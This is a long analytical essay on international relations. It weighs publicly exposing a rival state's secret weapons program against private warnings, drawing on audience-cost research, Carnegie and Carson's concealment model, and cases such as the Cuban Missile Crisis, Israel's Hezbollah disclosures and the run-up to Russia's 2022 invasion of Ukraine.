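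Private threats may be only slightly less credible than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how firmly countries would stand in a crisis. Both kinds of threat made a country seem more resolved, and public ones worked better, but the effects were small. But ordinary citizens reading scenarios are a poor stand-in for a foreign cabinet.

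Publicity has undone at least one private concession. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) recount that Brazil secretly agreed in 1975 to cancel an order for German nuclear reprocessing plants in return for American arms and security guarantees. Brazil abandoned the agreement after it leaked to the American press. A leak is not a deliberate exposure, and other objections in Brazil may have contributed, but the sequence fits Kurizaki's argument.

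### Whether an authoritarian government pays for yielding

This whole argument depends on b. Many of the governments likely to run secret programs face no competitive elections, so they might seem able to abandon a program publicly without political harm.

In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argues that most autocrats answer to somebody. She says a leader faces audience costs only if some group at home is able and willing to act together to punish him, the group thinks backing down from a threat is worse than never having made one, and foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. Regimes run by a politburo or a junta can often meet these conditions. But the colleagues of a personal dictator such as Saddam Hussein cannot safely conspire against him, and they may lose their own positions if he falls.

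Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a leader would suffer at home for dropping a threat, the target should take the threat more seriously and resist with military action less often. Controlling for factors such as military strength and geography, she estimated that targets would resist a stable democracy about 27 percent of the time and a single-party state about as often. They would resist a military regime about 37 percent of the time and a personal dictatorship about 48 percent, though the difference between military regimes and democracies could be due to chance. Earlier researchers had found that democracies made more credible threats than autocracies, but Weeks found that this advantage came from treating all autocracies as one group.

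These figures cover governments that make threats, whereas an exposed state has either received a threat or faces none. If it has never vowed to keep its program, giving the program up would not be backing down in Weeks's sense. The evidence still suggests that senior officials in a single-party state can hold a leader to account over foreign policy, and they would probably resent a public humiliation.

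But those officials probably know about the secret program already. Weeks notes that even without a free press, a leader would struggle to hide a retreat from regime insiders. Secrecy does not protect him from the people who can remove him if they learn that he gave in to a private warning. So if exposure makes yielding more harmful to an autocrat, the added harm must come mainly from the wider public or from lost standing abroad. The protection Kurizaki attributes to secrecy may therefore be weaker for autocrats than for elected leaders.

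Researchers have studied the wider public most closely in China. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment that presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested how leaders could make a concession easier for the public to accept. Leaders could reduce the pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing what a war would do to the economy. But American military threats could make the public more hostile. A government that threatened Beijing when presenting its evidence might therefore make it harder for Beijing to comply.

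*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports similarly mixed results from two survey experiments in China. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events in the country's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Propaganda that presented restraint now as a route to success later also raised approval.

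Both pairs of researchers found that the public can put pressure on the government and that the government has several ways to relieve it. Their scenarios concerned territory, about which many Chinese citizens already have strong feelings. Few people have such feelings about a laboratory they have just learned about, and a government can deny that the laboratory exists.

An authoritarian government can sometimes decide how much public pressure it faces. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that foreign governments can learn from whether leaders allow or stifle nationalist protests, because protests are risky and become hard to repress. A leader who wants to settle can stifle them, while one who wants to show that he cannot give way can deliberately raise his own b by allowing them.

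Foreign experts seem to take such displays seriously. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) presented a hypothetical crisis with China to 799 international affairs experts in Asia, Australia, Britain and the United States. While the crisis stayed private, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After the scenario introduced Chinese public opinion, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. Chinese publicity also pushed experts toward approving a military response more often than toward caution. So a public quarrel can lead the discloser's advisers to take a harder line even if the rival's leaders privately remain free to compromise.

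This suggests that exposure does make yielding more damaging for a single-party government, but perhaps not by much. In the running example, if b is 20 instead of 40, the rival stops when it thinks the chance of attack is above one half. After exposure it puts that chance at 60 percent, so it stops, and the table's last row would read "Stops" in both columns.

### Other states that might follow

Even if exposure has no effect on the rival, it may affect other governments. Carson and Allison Carnegie, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied this for nuclear weapons. Most scholars had assumed that publicizing violations strengthens international rules by shaming violators and reassuring everyone else that they will hear about cheating. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can also weaken the rules. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government that learns how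 many others break a rule concludes that breaking it would bring less disgrace. Under the threat mechanism, a government that learns of a particular violation feels endangered and breaks the rule to defend itself.

Their model has three states. An enforcer, E, wants as few violations as possible. A state A may secretly build a weapon. E can see whether it has, but a third state, B, cannot. If A has violated the rule, E either publishes the evidence or hides it, and hiding it slightly lowers E's payoff. After publication, A can give up the program and escape punishment, or keep it and accept sanctions. B then decides whether to build a weapon of its own. If E has published nothing, B has only its suspicions, which may not justify the expense.

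E publishes if it can make A give up the program, because B then sees the rule upheld and has no reason to arm. E also publishes if B would not react. It hides the violation when it cannot reverse it and publication would lead B to violate the rule too. A government is therefore most likely to keep quiet about the programs it is least able to stop.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with 13 nuclear programs that the United States knew of after 1967. They found that American officials hid five, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990, and publicized the other eight. All 13 decisions fit the model, though Carnegie and Carson concede that there were several other reasons for hiding Pakistan's program. They also define publicity loosely, to include telling other governments in confidence and authorizing leaks to the press. In the mid-1970s, American officials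 avoided openly criticizing South Korea, but they consulted possible nuclear suppliers, leaked to reporters and threatened to cut aid and loans. These methods were closer to private pressure than to exposure as this reference defines it. South Korea suspended its weapons program in December 1976.

Israel is the most fully described case. American analysts had expected since 1961 that Israel would have a bomb by 1966 or 1967, and by 1969 they had concluded that it had one. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give it up and that Washington could not force one to. Officials feared that if the arsenal became an established fact, Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or eventually build weapons themselves. They also worried about countries much farther away, and a State Department memo warned that others able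 to build a bomb would be more likely to do so and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Kissinger told Nixon in July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding. Israel would not test or declare its weapons, and the United States would probably stop pressing it to give them up. *The New York Times* reported the arsenal in July 1970, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the government had authorized the leak. Officials had expected some news to leak but hoped enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back for five to ten years.

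Carnegie and Carson argue that friendship with Israel cannot be the whole explanation for Washington's silence about its program, because Washington also hid the programs of India and Iraq, neither of which was an ally. They also consider whether officials kept quiet about programs they could not stop because publicity would have made them look weak. Officials would be expected to have this motive if exposure commits the discloser to act. But Carnegie and Carson found little or no discussion of it in the documents, and Washington publicized the Argentine and Brazilian programs without expecting to end either.

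This is some evidence against the view that exposure binds the discloser, although officials who fear looking weak may avoid putting it in writing. American officials did worry about being blamed for letting Israel get the bomb. From the late 1970s they also had a legal reason for silence. Congress had passed laws requiring sanctions against countries that pursued nuclear weapons, so publicly acknowledging a program could oblige the government to impose them. Such a statute commits a discloser more reliably than voters do, but only to the sanctions it requires.

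### How silence can reward secret programs

Governments that routinely keep each other's secrets make secret programs safer to start. Carson conceded in the E-International Relations interview that such collusion probably creates something of a moral hazard, because a government confident that nobody will expose it may be more willing to intervene. He said that collusion, considered in isolation, makes conflicts safe for foreign involvement.

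The running example shows how large the effect could be. Under private warnings, a rival that the discloser catches can stop without losing anything. Under exposure, its best choice in the table is to continue and risk attack, which is worth −32. If the chance of getting caught is 60 percent and the program is worth 40 if it stays hidden, a rival deciding whether to begin would expect to gain 16 under private warnings and to lose about 3 under exposure. The same political damage that makes a program hard to abandon after exposure helps deter governments from starting one. A government thinking only about the program it has just discovered will tend to ignore this deterrent effect, since it is too late to deter that program.

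Carson answers that a government can punish a rival without exposing it. He and Keren Yarhi-Milo have studied whether covert retaliation can harm its target and show resolve. In principle, a government that discovers a secret program could warn the rival privately and sabotage part of the program, which would punish the rival but still let it stop without public embarrassment. However, most other governments considering a program of their own would not find out about the punishment, so it would not deter them.

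Carnegie and Carson find a related problem in their model. If B knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, silence cannot reassure it, and it may arm against a program that does not exist. The enforcer would like to promise to reveal every violation, but nobody would believe it, because it would have strong reasons to hide a program it could not stop. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced while Washington was playing it down. Governments then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers to look for undeclared work. Carnegie and Carson think fear of further concealment was part of the reason.

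Silence also works only while others cannot see what the government sees. Winter-Levy thinks Carson gives too little attention to commercial satellite images, smartphones and groups such as Bellingcat, whose researchers have identified Russian agents from public data. Carson expects governments to adapt by relying more on open secrets. An open secret may still leave a rival room to retreat, since no official has accused it of anything. It helps the silent government less, because that government would have to explain to its voters and allies how long it had known.

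## The case that exposure gives the discloser leverage

Supporters of exposure answer the case for silence in two ways. The first is that publishing does commit the discloser to act, which is an advantage because a rival that expects an attack has more reason to stop. The second is that publication hurts the rival directly, even without a commitment, by disrupting the program and drawing other governments into the dispute. A government relying on the first argument wants to face serious consequences if it fails to act, while one relying on the second would rather limit them.

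### Leverage from tied hands

Three years after publishing his model of audience costs, Fearon compared two ways for a leader to convince a rival that he is serious (*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, 1997). He can tie his hands, creating a penalty he suffers only if he fails to follow through. Or he can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which he pays for whether or not the rival gives way.

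In the running example, suppose the government publishes nothing and instead spends 20 on a military exercise that leaves its chances in an attack unchanged. If the rival persists, the government loses a total of 70 by leaving the program alone and 80 by acting, so it still prefers to leave the program alone. Exposure adds 20 only to the loss from doing nothing, which makes acting the smaller loss. If the rival stops, the government has still lost 20 by holding the exercise, whereas it would have lost nothing by publishing.

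In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

Exposure is partly a sunk cost and partly a way of tying hands. A discloser may lose a source by publishing, and that loss stands whether or not it later acts. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, examined military mobilization, another mixed signal, which costs money at once and also ties hands by improving the odds of winning a war. He found that bluffing becomes possible when one move does both. Exposure does not improve the odds of a successful attack, and may worsen them by warning the rival, so his result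 does not carry over directly. It is still a reason not to assume that a government willing to sacrifice a good source must be ready to fight.

Politicians seem to notice both kinds of signal. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in a survey experiment that each kind affected how resolved members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, judged a country to be. A disclosure without a threat is harder to interpret, and a foreign cabinet might see it as anything from a final warning to a substitute for action.

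### How likely success has to be

Let p be the chance that exposure makes the rival stop, in which case the discloser loses nothing. If the rival persists, the discloser acts and loses 60, so the expected loss from exposure is 60 × (1 − p). If the discloser stays silent, it loses 50 for certain. Exposure is therefore better if p is greater than 1/6, or about 17 percent. This threshold is low because the discloser loses only 10 more by acting than by leaving the program alone.

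Exposure needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile if the discloser could apply private pressure instead. Suppose private pressure would work 30 percent of the time, and the discloser would leave the program alone if the pressure failed. The expected loss from private pressure is then 0.7 × 50, or 35. Exposure does better only if its chance of success is greater than 5/12, or about 42 percent.

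| Chance that exposure stops the rival | Expected loss from exposure | Better than silence (50)? | Better than private pressure (35)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | No | No |
| 20% | 48 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 36 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 30 | Yes | Yes |

These figures leave out the harm from losing a source. If that loss reduces the payoff from exposure by 5 whatever the rival does, the threshold above which exposure is better than silence rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

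These figures also depend on the discloser being willing to act if exposure fails. A government that would lose 80 by acting and 70 by doing nothing will do nothing, so publishing is a bluff. Publishing is then better than silence only if the chance that exposure succeeds is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. The government may still publish if it thinks the rival cannot tell it apart from a more determined one.

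A government can also try private pressure first and publish only if that fails. If exposure then has a 25 percent chance of success, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.75 × 60, or 31.5, which is less than the expected loss from stopping after the private attempt. But a rival that has already ignored a private warning is probably more stubborn than average, and it has had time to hide things. If the chance of success after a failed private approach is below 1/6, the discloser should keep quiet.

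### Leverage without a threat

Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, argue that publishing intelligence can coerce a rival even if the discloser makes no threat. Publication shows the rival that someone has penetrated its plans and may be able to attack them. The rival has to look for the breach and change how it works, which takes time and spreads distrust among its people. They also argue that a target can easily defy a private message, whereas public disclosure is hard to ignore because it engages several audiences at once. Kurizaki argued, though, that those same audiences make it harder for the target to yield.

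If the rival expects no attack, it gains 40 by continuing and loses b by being seen to stop. It will therefore stop only if disruption and outside pressure together would make it lose more than 40 + b. If b is 40, that threshold is 80, the same as its loss in an attack. Publicity alone will seldom hurt that much. However, the discloser can benefit even if the rival never stops. If disruption delays the program and the delay is worth more than 20 to the discloser, the benefit outweighs the inaction cost, and the discloser is better off than if it had stayed silent.

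Israel's campaign against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed movement in Lebanon, fits this description fairly well. Israel wanted to stop Hezbollah and Iran from making precision-guided missiles in Lebanon. It was already bombing military hardware in Syria, but Hezbollah had threatened severe punishment for Israeli attacks on Lebanese soil, so Israel relied on diplomacy and publicity there.

The campaign began in 2017, when the head of Israeli military intelligence said in a public lecture that Iran was setting up factories for precision weapons in Lebanon and that Israel could not remain indifferent. Press reports about a possible strike grew into a war scare. That September the Israeli chief of staff said no precision capability in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets, which may mean work had stalled. By early 2018 the press was reporting on the factories again.

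In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the United Nations General Assembly a map of three sites in Beirut where, he said, Hezbollah was converting rockets into precision missiles. A senior Israeli intelligence official cited by Riemer and Sobelman claimed that Hezbollah evacuated the sites within days and had to find new ones. An analyst quoted in JNS's *After exposure of Beirut missile sites, Hezbollah and Lebanon conduct damage control* also said a Western diplomatic source had warned the Lebanese authorities that European airlines might boycott Beirut's airport.

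But Hezbollah continued the program. Israel had wanted other governments to press Iran and Hezbollah to abandon it, and Riemer and Sobelman describe its success in this as limited. Israel exposed more activity in 2019 and more sites in Beirut in 2020. Soon after Netanyahu's speech, INSS, an Israeli security think tank, had asked whether the aim was to prevent production or only to delay it. These events support, at most, the claim that exposure delayed production, and the evidence for that comes largely from Israeli officials, who had reason to present the campaign as effective.

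The campaign is also a poor test of publicity without threats. Israel had a record of striking first, and Riemer and Sobelman note that a disclosure by such a state can signal an upcoming attack. They conclude that disclosure is often not enough alone and has more potential when combined with credible threats and military force. Some of publicity's apparent effect may therefore have come from fear of an Israeli attack.

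Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia is a cleaner case, because nobody expected Turkey to attack. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on October 2, 2018. For weeks afterwards, Turkish officials leaked details of the killing to the press. VOA (2018) reported that President Recep Tayyip Erdogan had hinted that he personally approved the leaks. Ankara wanted an international audience, and a Turkish official quoted in Proto Thema's *Why Turkey is leaking Khashoggi details to the media* (2018) said that it did not want to frame the killing as a bilateral issue with the Saudis.

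The leaks changed what Saudi Arabia was willing to admit. Riyadh first claimed that Khashoggi had left the consulate alive, then acknowledged that he was dead but blamed rogue officials. On October 23 Erdogan described a carefully planned political killing. As GZERO Media (2018) noted, he did not release the recordings that Turkish intelligence reportedly had or name Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In November he said that officials from Saudi Arabia, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had listened to recordings. Turkey never published them, according to Riemer and Sobelman (2023), so it could keep raising the pressure and still have evidence left to release.

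Turkey did not get much further. Saudi Arabia refused to extradite the suspects and never accepted that the crown prince was responsible. He kept his position and President Trump's support. In 2022 a Turkish court transferred the suspects' trial to Saudi Arabia. Turkey's publicity had forced admissions about a crime that was already over, which is easier than making a government abandon something it still wants.

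Publicity can work faster when other governments are ready to act on it. In September 2023 the United States saw Serbia massing troops and heavy weapons near its border with Kosovo. Calabresi (2024), in *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, describes how the White House declassified details of the buildup in two days and announced them to reporters. European governments put new pressure on Serbia, Britain announced that it would send more troops to Kosovo, and Serbian forces began to pull back within days. NATO already had troops in Kosovo, so Serbia had to consider the risk of a military confrontation as well as bad publicity.

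The effects of exposure are hard to predict. In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, Riemer and Podeh (2026) use Israel's 1960s campaign against German scientists working on Egypt's missile program to show that such campaigns can fall short of their aims, have unintended effects, or backfire on the discloser. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, Riemer (2022) adds weakened deterrence and ridicule to the risks.

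### What it costs to limit the commitment

A discloser that relies on publicity will want to keep its inaction cost low. If it reduces that cost from 20 to 5, it will do nothing when the rival persists, and lose 55. Exposure is then better than silence if the chance of success is above 1/11, whereas before the chance had to be above 1/6.

But the rival can work this out too. In one version of the example in the previous section, exposure raised the rival's estimate of the chance of attack from 20 to 80 percent, and the rival stopped. With an inaction cost of 5, the estimate would stay at 20 percent and the rival would continue. A discloser that limits its commitment is therefore less likely to meet its target, even though the target is easier.

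A government that exposes a rival's secret program gives up relatively little pressure on the rival if it chooses its response before publishing. It then has a considered answer when reporters ask what it will do, and the rival sees a government that is already acting. The difficulty is keeping the discovery secret long enough to choose a response.

### Kennedy's week of secrecy

John F. Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. According to TIME, he agreed that day that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade the island. He then kept the discovery secret for six days, hosting a lunch for the crown prince of Libya and flying to Connecticut for a campaign trip while a small group of advisers argued over what to do.

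By the weekend the group had reached what Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis 50th Anniversary* calls an unsteady consensus for a naval blockade, with preparations for an invasion if that failed. Kennedy had the government brief Congress and allies, and on October 22 he told the public about the missiles and the blockade together. If the news had broken on the 16th, he would have had to answer questions while bombing was the leading option. Nobody can know whether he would have ordered the bombing, but the delay gave him time to find a less violent response.

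The secrecy did not free Kennedy from having to respond. He had warned in September that the United States would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba, before he knew that the Soviet Union was putting them there. But he could still choose how to respond. A blockade stopped new deliveries but left the existing missiles in place, and by announcing it he signaled to Moscow that he would not begin with an attack. He kept up the pressure by presenting the blockade as a first step.

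Waiting carried other risks. The CIA estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, and the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover* recounts that Kennedy knew a leak became more likely the longer he waited.

His advisers also considered a private approach, which would have given the other side a chance to back down quietly. The transcript of that evening's discussion, University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, records a proposal to send Fidel Castro an oral message through a third party, telling him what Washington knew and giving him 24 hours to respond. Secretary of State Dean Rusk pointed out that Castro might use the warning to move antiaircraft weapons to the sites, making a strike harder.

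Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara objected more broadly that an open political approach to Castro, Khrushchev and the allies "almost stops subsequent military action," because the missiles might become usable during the talks, making an attack too dangerous. He feared that approaching the rival without a response ready would make the United States less able to act, which is the opposite of what the commitment argument predicts. Kennedy did not confront the Soviet Union privately before his speech, even when he met its foreign minister on October 18.

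### Smaller demands and other publishers

The discloser can also make its demand easier to meet. If it asks the rival to admit inspectors rather than dismantle the program, the rival can agree without confessing to anything. Suppose this reduces the political damage the rival suffers by yielding from 40 to 10, and inspections would end the program just as surely. The rival would then yield if it put the chance of attack above 42 percent, compared with 67 percent before.

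In practice, inspections may not end a secret program, because the rival may admit inspectors to one building and carry on in another, or clean up before they arrive. In the 2018 speech in which he showed the Beirut map, Netanyahu also identified what he called a secret atomic warehouse in Tehran. Riemer and Sobelman think the disclosure may have given the International Atomic Energy Agency extra motivation to inspect it, and cite reports that inspectors found incriminating evidence. That strengthened Israel's case but did not end Iran's nuclear program. Demanding an inspection can also create a new commitment for the exposing government, because the public will notice if the rival refuses.

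If the discloser makes a demand without a deadline, there is no particular day on which everyone can see that it has failed to act. But the rival can then stall, and if the program is close to completion, a delay may be all it needs to finish. The discloser can recover some of the lost pressure by setting a deadline in private. In his speech, Kennedy called for the missiles' removal without setting a date, but five days later his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer the next day.

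A government can also have somebody else publish the evidence. The Lebanese missile project first became public in a Kuwaiti newspaper, according to INSS. In 2019 Israel's army spokesman released information about one Iranian-backed project while Fox News revealed another, citing "Western intelligence sources," according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's yellow card to Iran, Hezbollah over precision missile project* (2019). No government had to explain what it would do about the Fox News story. But an anonymous report is easier for the rival to dismiss, and a government that will not put its name to the evidence looks less likely to fight over it. If its role becomes public, it may still be asked what it will do.

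### Ukraine and the exclusion of force

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States combined several of these methods while ruling out fighting. American intelligence chiefs told President Biden in mid-October 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade. In early November, Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to confront Vladimir Putin privately. Burns described the American evidence to Putin by phone and warned of consequences. Taipei Times (2026) recounts that Putin ignored him and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea. The private approach had few downsides, but Putin gave no sign that he would reconsider.

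Officials worked on the response before most of the disclosures. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes a White House team that wrote playbooks for different Russian actions, from a show of force to an occupation of most of Ukraine. The administration's priorities were to help Ukraine defend itself, keep NATO united and avoid a war with Russia. It also shared intelligence privately with allies. Although French and German officials remained unconvinced that Russia would invade, the allies eventually agreed to plan for an invasion.

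The White House then combined declassified intelligence with commercial satellite photographs and gave the package to *The Washington Post*, which published the story on December 3. The White House went public partly because the secret might have come out anyway. Eric Green, then the White House's senior director for Russia, told Calabresi that it would have been "an untenable situation" if people later learned what the government had known. The risk of a leak also lowers the break-even chance. Suppose there is an even chance that the secret will leak, and that a leak brings the same penalty for inaction as exposure. Silence then has an expected loss of 55, because the government will act and lose 60 if the secret gets out. Exposure does better if its chance of success is above 1/12.

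On February 3, 2022, U.S. officials accused Russia of planning to stage an attack and film fake victims as a pretext for invading. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department spokesman repeated the allegation. Withholding evidence to protect the source made the disclosure less persuasive. Still, an explosion in separatist-held Donetsk on February 18 gave Moscow little diplomatic cover, even though local leaders took it as an occasion to call for Russian help. The White House spokesman John Kirby claimed that the disclosures had delayed the invasion by at least a week. He had an interest in saying so, and a week's delay achieved little if the aim was to prevent the war.

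Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO together over Ukraine. That result was important for the administration and did not depend on Putin changing his mind, though disclosure failed to stop him from invading.

Putin could have backed down without admitting it. The Cipher Brief's *Could Ukraine end up as a War of Words?* notes that the disclosures led him to deny repeatedly that he planned to invade, while his foreign policy aide accused American officials of whipping up hysteria. If Russia had then sent its troops home, Putin could have said that the Americans had been wrong. A rival that denies its plans may therefore lose little by dropping them, especially if the evidence is open to dispute. In the running example, b could fall close to zero, and outside pressure that harmed the rival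 by a little over 40 would be enough. The discloser would have to accept looking foolish even though its warning had worked.

Critics blame the failure partly on Biden's statement in December that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. The Washington Times (2022) argued that this let Putin count on facing no American forces and appeared to strengthen his resolve. The White House press secretary said on February 16 that all options were on the table, but this was less credible after Biden's statement.

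It is doubtful that ruling out force caused the invasion, because Burns had left Moscow a month earlier believing that Putin had already decided to attack. Putin also might not have believed a threat to go to war with a nuclear power over a country outside NATO. But ruling out force removed any leverage that uncertainty about American intervention might have given Washington. That left mainly sanctions and weapons for Ukraine, and Putin had prepared for sanctions. According to Jones, Russia had built up financial reserves, and Putin expected Europe's dependence on Russian oil and gas to limit its response.

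## Whether publics punish a government that exposes a danger and does nothing

In the running example, the discloser loses 20 if it publishes and then does nothing. The claim that exposure commits a government to act, or gives it leverage by tying its hands, depends on that loss being real. Critics doubt that voters would impose much of it. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers describe an invented crisis, randomly vary a detail between groups of respondents and compare how the groups rate the leader. Nearly all of these experiments are about broken threats, but a government may disclose a program without making any threat.

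### Punishment for empty threats

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) reported the first direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. He asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. One group read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Another read that he had threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, its motives, its strength and the American interests involved, and the penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions. It was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating.

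Respondents often gave the reason that audience cost theory predicts. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 percent explained their disapproval by saying that the president had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61 percent after excluding those who thought he was incompetent for misreading the situation.

Tomz's comparison cannot measure how much the public punishes inaction, though, because respondents in both groups knew about the invasion and the president did nothing about it in either version. Any anger at his passivity would be present in both groups and cancel out. The 16 points measure what a threat adds when the public already knows about the danger, whereas the 20 in the running example is what exposure adds when the public would otherwise not know about it.

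Some of the 16 points may be punishment for threatening force at all, known as a belligerence cost, rather than for inconsistency. When Kertzer and Brutger separated the two, they concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

Some invented approval ratings show how the two can be pulled apart. Suppose 60 percent of voters approve of a president who stays out, 54 percent approve of one who threatens force and uses it, and 44 percent approve of one who threatens force and retreats. The empty threat has then reduced approval by 16 points. Six of those points are the belligerence cost, because even the president who kept his word lost them, and the other ten are the inconsistency cost. (The division is rough, since a president who fights may also gain or lose support because of the war.)

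A government that publishes evidence without a threat should avoid the six points, and probably most of the ten. If these were the only reasons voters punish a passive leader, the 20 would almost disappear. The reaction also depends on the audience, since hawkish citizens tend to worry about inconsistency harming the country's reputation, while dovish ones worry just as much about belligerence. A disclosure without a threat gives doves little to object to, and hawks would have to object to the inaction itself.

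Voters may also punish a government because it looks incompetent. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, argue that earlier experiments did not separate incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency, and they question whether the evidence supports the usual theory. This possibility should worry a government that exposes a danger, because voters can find a leader incompetent even if he has broken no promise. They might do so if the government announces an alarming discovery and then seems to have no plan.

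Approval ratings after a retreat also measure only the penalty for inaction, while a government that exposes a program must weigh that against the penalty for acting. A researcher therefore has to estimate both. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticize Tomz for not comparing the penalty for an empty threat with the political penalty for going to war. In two large survey experiments, they measured presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. They also found that presidents can influence the size of the audience cost through their rhetoric. If so, the penalty a government faces for inaction depends partly on its own rhetoric, which fits the earlier point that much depends on what officials say after they publish.

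### Promises to stay out, excuses and milder actions

Levy and his co-authors reasoned that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They divided 2,226 respondents into six groups and gave them a scenario close to Tomz's. The president either threatened to intervene or promised to stay out, and then either used force or did not. In two of the groups where he changed course, he explained that he had received new information.

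The president lost support whichever way he reversed himself, but he lost more by dropping a threat than by breaking a promise to stay out. A government that publishes intelligence while ruling out force, as the Biden administration did over Ukraine, therefore has less to lose by doing nothing but more to lose by acting. In the running example, if the discloser would lose more than 10 by breaking a promise not to act, it will leave the program alone even with the full inaction cost of 20.

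Levy and colleagues also point out that most of this research is ambiguous because the president in the usual control group says publicly that the country will stay out, instead of saying nothing. Voters might react differently to a president who used force after making no statement. A government that exposes a secret program but keeps its options open has likewise promised neither to act nor to refrain, and the standard experiments don't test this case.

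In experiments, new information gave a president a strong excuse for going back on his word. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in a study modeled on Tomz's, published in 2012. Snyder and Borghard, summarizing an earlier version, report that whether people punished the president depended most on how well he could control what they learned early in the crisis. Audience costs "shrink dramatically" when he can point to new information that makes retreat the prudent choice. Levy's team later found the same effect, and new information helped a president who dropped a threat more than one who broke a promise to stay out. Their respondents even rewarded a president who dropped a threat because of new information.

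In one real case, the Reagan administration backed away from a threat against Nicaragua after realizing that the Soviet Union was not sending it the MiG fighters the administration had feared. A government that has exposed a secret program could likewise announce that the program has stalled or is less advanced than analysts had thought. Few outsiders could check the claim, which would give the government an advantage over most leaders in this position. But it would also be revising an assessment that it had published to alarm people. Opponents could ask which assessment was wrong, and the government's next disclosure would be harder to believe. The excuse would not last if the rival's program kept passing visible milestones.

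Leaders can also do something milder than what they threatened. In survey experiments published in 2019, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who did this lost less support than leaders who simply backed down. A government that exposes a program without naming a response should find substitution easier still, since the public has no promised action to compare with the sanctions or the diplomatic protest. Lin-Greenberg's result therefore adds plausibility to the version of the example where sanctions cost the government 5 and satisfied the public while the rival's program survived.

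But Snyder and Borghard, following Tomz, treat a token use of force as making a leader more vulnerable to public punishment, because it raises the stakes without achieving the aim. Milder action probably protects a leader only if voters accept it as a response to the danger. Sanctions might prolong the criticism if the government announces them as the way to stop a program and they visibly fail.

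### What voters believe about the evidence

People will not punish a government for ignoring a danger they doubt exists. Some experiments have therefore varied what the public knows about a hostile act, or how sure it can be, which brings them closer to cases of exposure.

*Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) describes an experiment in which Hedgecock and Sukin varied how certain the government said it was about who had carried out an attack. The stated certainty strongly affected public support for retaliation. Respondents saw no evidence apart from a terse official statement, and the accused government did not reply. The result suggests that a government exposing a danger can influence how much action the public wants by choosing between "high confidence" and something weaker. The White House's careful wording about Syrian sarin in April 2013 would have influenced public demand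 for action in this way, whether or not that was its purpose.

An exposed state will usually reply, most often with a denial. Bloch and McManus tested whether a denial still matters when the evidence contradicts it. Americans read a fictional news report in which ships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two, along with evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the accused government had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied any involvement. Respondents rated four responses, from public condemnation to invasion, and the researchers combined the ratings into a 0-to-100 scale of support for escalation.

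| Experiment | Respondents | Accused state and evidence | Effect of the denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 954 | Iran; independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Down nearly 14 points |
| September 2022 | 477 | Qatar; independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | Down by about half as much again |
| July 2023 | 492 | Iran; eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | Down by less than a quarter of the effect in the first experiment |

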